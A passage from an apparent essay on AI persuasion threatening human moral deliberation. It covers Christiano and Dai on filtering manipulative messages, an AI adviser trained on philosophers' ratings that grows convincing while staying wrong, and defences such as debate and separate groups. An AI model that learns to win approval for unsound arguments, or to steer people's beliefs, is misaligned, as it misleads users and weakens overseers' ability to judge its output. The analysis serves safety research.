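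The derivation still holds when the arguer is trying to win, but it becomes hard to use. Ruth's assistant needed to know that the recruiter's message makes teachers who should stay say "leave" 60 per cent of the time. For a question about working hours, the assistant could learn such a figure from teachers who later found out the answer. But there are no such records for whether loyalty to an employer is a virtue at all, and the assistant may be very confident in the wrong figures.

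Christiano replied that the pattern of an attacker's choices can expose him even if no single remark does. Suppose each natural remark is equally likely to push Ruth toward leaving or toward staying. The attacker thinks of three natural remarks each time and uses one that pushes toward leaving if there is one, which happens 7 times out of 8. If 9 of his 10 remarks push toward leaving, that record is about 38 times as likely from him as from an honest friend. The assistant can't be sure after the first remark, but it can become suspicious before many errors have accumulated.

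Christiano himself identified the weakness in this reply. If leaving really is the better choice, an honest friend's remarks may also push toward it 7 times out of 8, and then the two records look the same. The assistant sees only the remarks the attacker sent, not the ones he discarded. Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but the person and the assistant don't, or when the assistant has reason to defer to a process that includes other people. But moral questions are often like that. He conceded that idealised deliberation is probably something people do together, and that this blurs the line between deliberation and manipulation.

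Dai also worried about the filter's effect on honest people. He imagined an assistant that predicts what an unmanipulated Dai would say and treats anything unexpected as a sign that someone has manipulated him. People also change their minds on their own, so the assistant would have to predict those changes too. Suppose Dai came to an unexpected view through his own thinking and wanted to tell Christiano. His own AI might warn him that doing so would make Christiano's AI more likely to block him. If he then kept quiet, Christiano would never hear the argument. Moral progress would come to depend more on what filters predict people will think than on what people actually think. The mistake could also become permanent, because nobody could safely propose a better filter when the proposal might itself be an attack.

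Christiano answered that he would rather have an assistant judge a message by its effects than by whether the sender seems compromised. But he agreed that in Dai's case his proposal would look a lot like what Dai had described. He had been thinking of people under attack while going about their ordinary business, whereas Dai was thinking of people trying to work out together what is right, when some may be saboteurs and none can find the answer alone. In that situation, Christiano would tell the assistant not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and he would put off the hard moral questions.

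His answer seems adequate for the recruiter, whose claims are mostly about the job. It is much less adequate for a friend who tries to persuade Ruth that she owes her pupils nothing. If the assistant ignores the friend's argument, Ruth loses whatever truth is in it, but if the assistant takes it into account, she may adopt his mistake.

### A well-meaning adviser that is wrong

An adviser can mislead people without intending to. Suppose a developer wants an AI to become better at moral philosophy and trains it on professional philosophers' ratings of its arguments. Of every 100 arguments it writes, 20 are sound. The philosophers approve 60 per cent of the sound arguments and 30 per cent of the unsound ones, which comes to 12 sound arguments and 24 unsound ones. Although they are twice as likely to approve a sound argument, two-thirds of the arguments that the training rewards are unsound.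 As the AI gets better at earning approval, it may become extremely convincing while its conclusions get no better.

Most of the defences against the recruiter wouldn't work against such an adviser. It has no hidden aim to disclose. It offers the best objections it knows and believes it has answered them. Noggle wouldn't call it manipulative, because it is trying to give people true beliefs. A debate opponent would help only if it noticed the flaw, and a copy of the same model, trained on the same ratings, might well miss it. If millions of people consulted the adviser and then arranged their laws and institutions to fit its conclusions, the mistake could be very hard to undo.

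A developer could ask for proofs instead of persuasive arguments, but few moral questions allow them. Another suggestion is to penalise the AI whenever it convinces raters of something the developer can prove false, in the hope of making it worse at persuading people of falsehoods in general. This would at least counter the usual incentive to convince raters whether or not a claim is true, but it might only teach the AI to avoid claims that the developer can disprove.

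The user's own assistant could warn that an argument is one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite. It could then ask whether she still wants to read this one. But a capable AI can probably find a persuasive argument against almost anything, including the truth, so the warning would apply to every letter, and reading the counterarguments could mislead her just as easily. Her friends might also stop sending her their thoughts if they expected her assistant to argue her out of them.

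Researchers disagree widely about how serious the danger from AI persuasion is, and nobody has data that could settle the question. One guessed that AI systems that aren't trying to do what people want are about 100 times as likely to be an existential problem as AI persuasion is, but called such figures very fake. For persuasion to be an existential problem, people would have to choose to use AI to persuade, AI would have to be better at persuading than at defending against persuasion, and the damage would have to be permanent. Another researcher in the same discussion put the ratio between 1 and 5.

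### Waiting, and thinking separately

Christiano's proposal to postpone moral deliberation would separate it from rapid technological change. People would first make sure they survive and keep their options open, then take up the hard questions when they had better tools and less to fear from each other. This would reduce the pressure to act on a brilliant argument as soon as it appears, and give philosophers time to find a flaw that nobody can see at first.

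But waiting doesn't reveal the flaw by itself, and people may not wait. Christiano worried that they would keep arguing online and tell their assistants not to protect them from what they read there. Some might ask an AI to strengthen their faith or loyalty to a cause because their friends would admire them for it, and others might copy them to avoid falling behind. He also asked whether communities could recover trust in each other afterwards. And some moral choices can't wait. A government that postpones deciding how to treat AI systems that may be conscious still has to treat them in some way in the meantime.

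People could also have many groups deliberate separately and compare their conclusions later. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions the Condorcet jury theorem, which gives conditions under which a majority is more likely to be right than its individual members. If five groups each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. If each group's chance is 40 per cent, the majority's is only 32 per cent. Voting can therefore make weak judgement worse, as debate might.

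The experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some support to having people judge separately. Combining the votes of human judges who had read debates, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve people's accuracy. In panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In panels of different models, minority judges more often gave up incorrect answers, and mixed panels of seven judges became more accurate through discussion.

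Separate groups protect people from a persuader who reaches only some of them, and from accidents such as the order in which a group hears the arguments. Disagreement between groups also shows that the question needs more work. But if all five groups consult the same persuasive adviser, their agreement is little more evidence than one group's opinion. Similarly, asking five friends to think separately about her job offer won't help Ruth much if the recruiter has already talked to all of them. The groups would need different advisers, trained by different people on different ratings, and even those advisers might share a mistake that most people find convincing.
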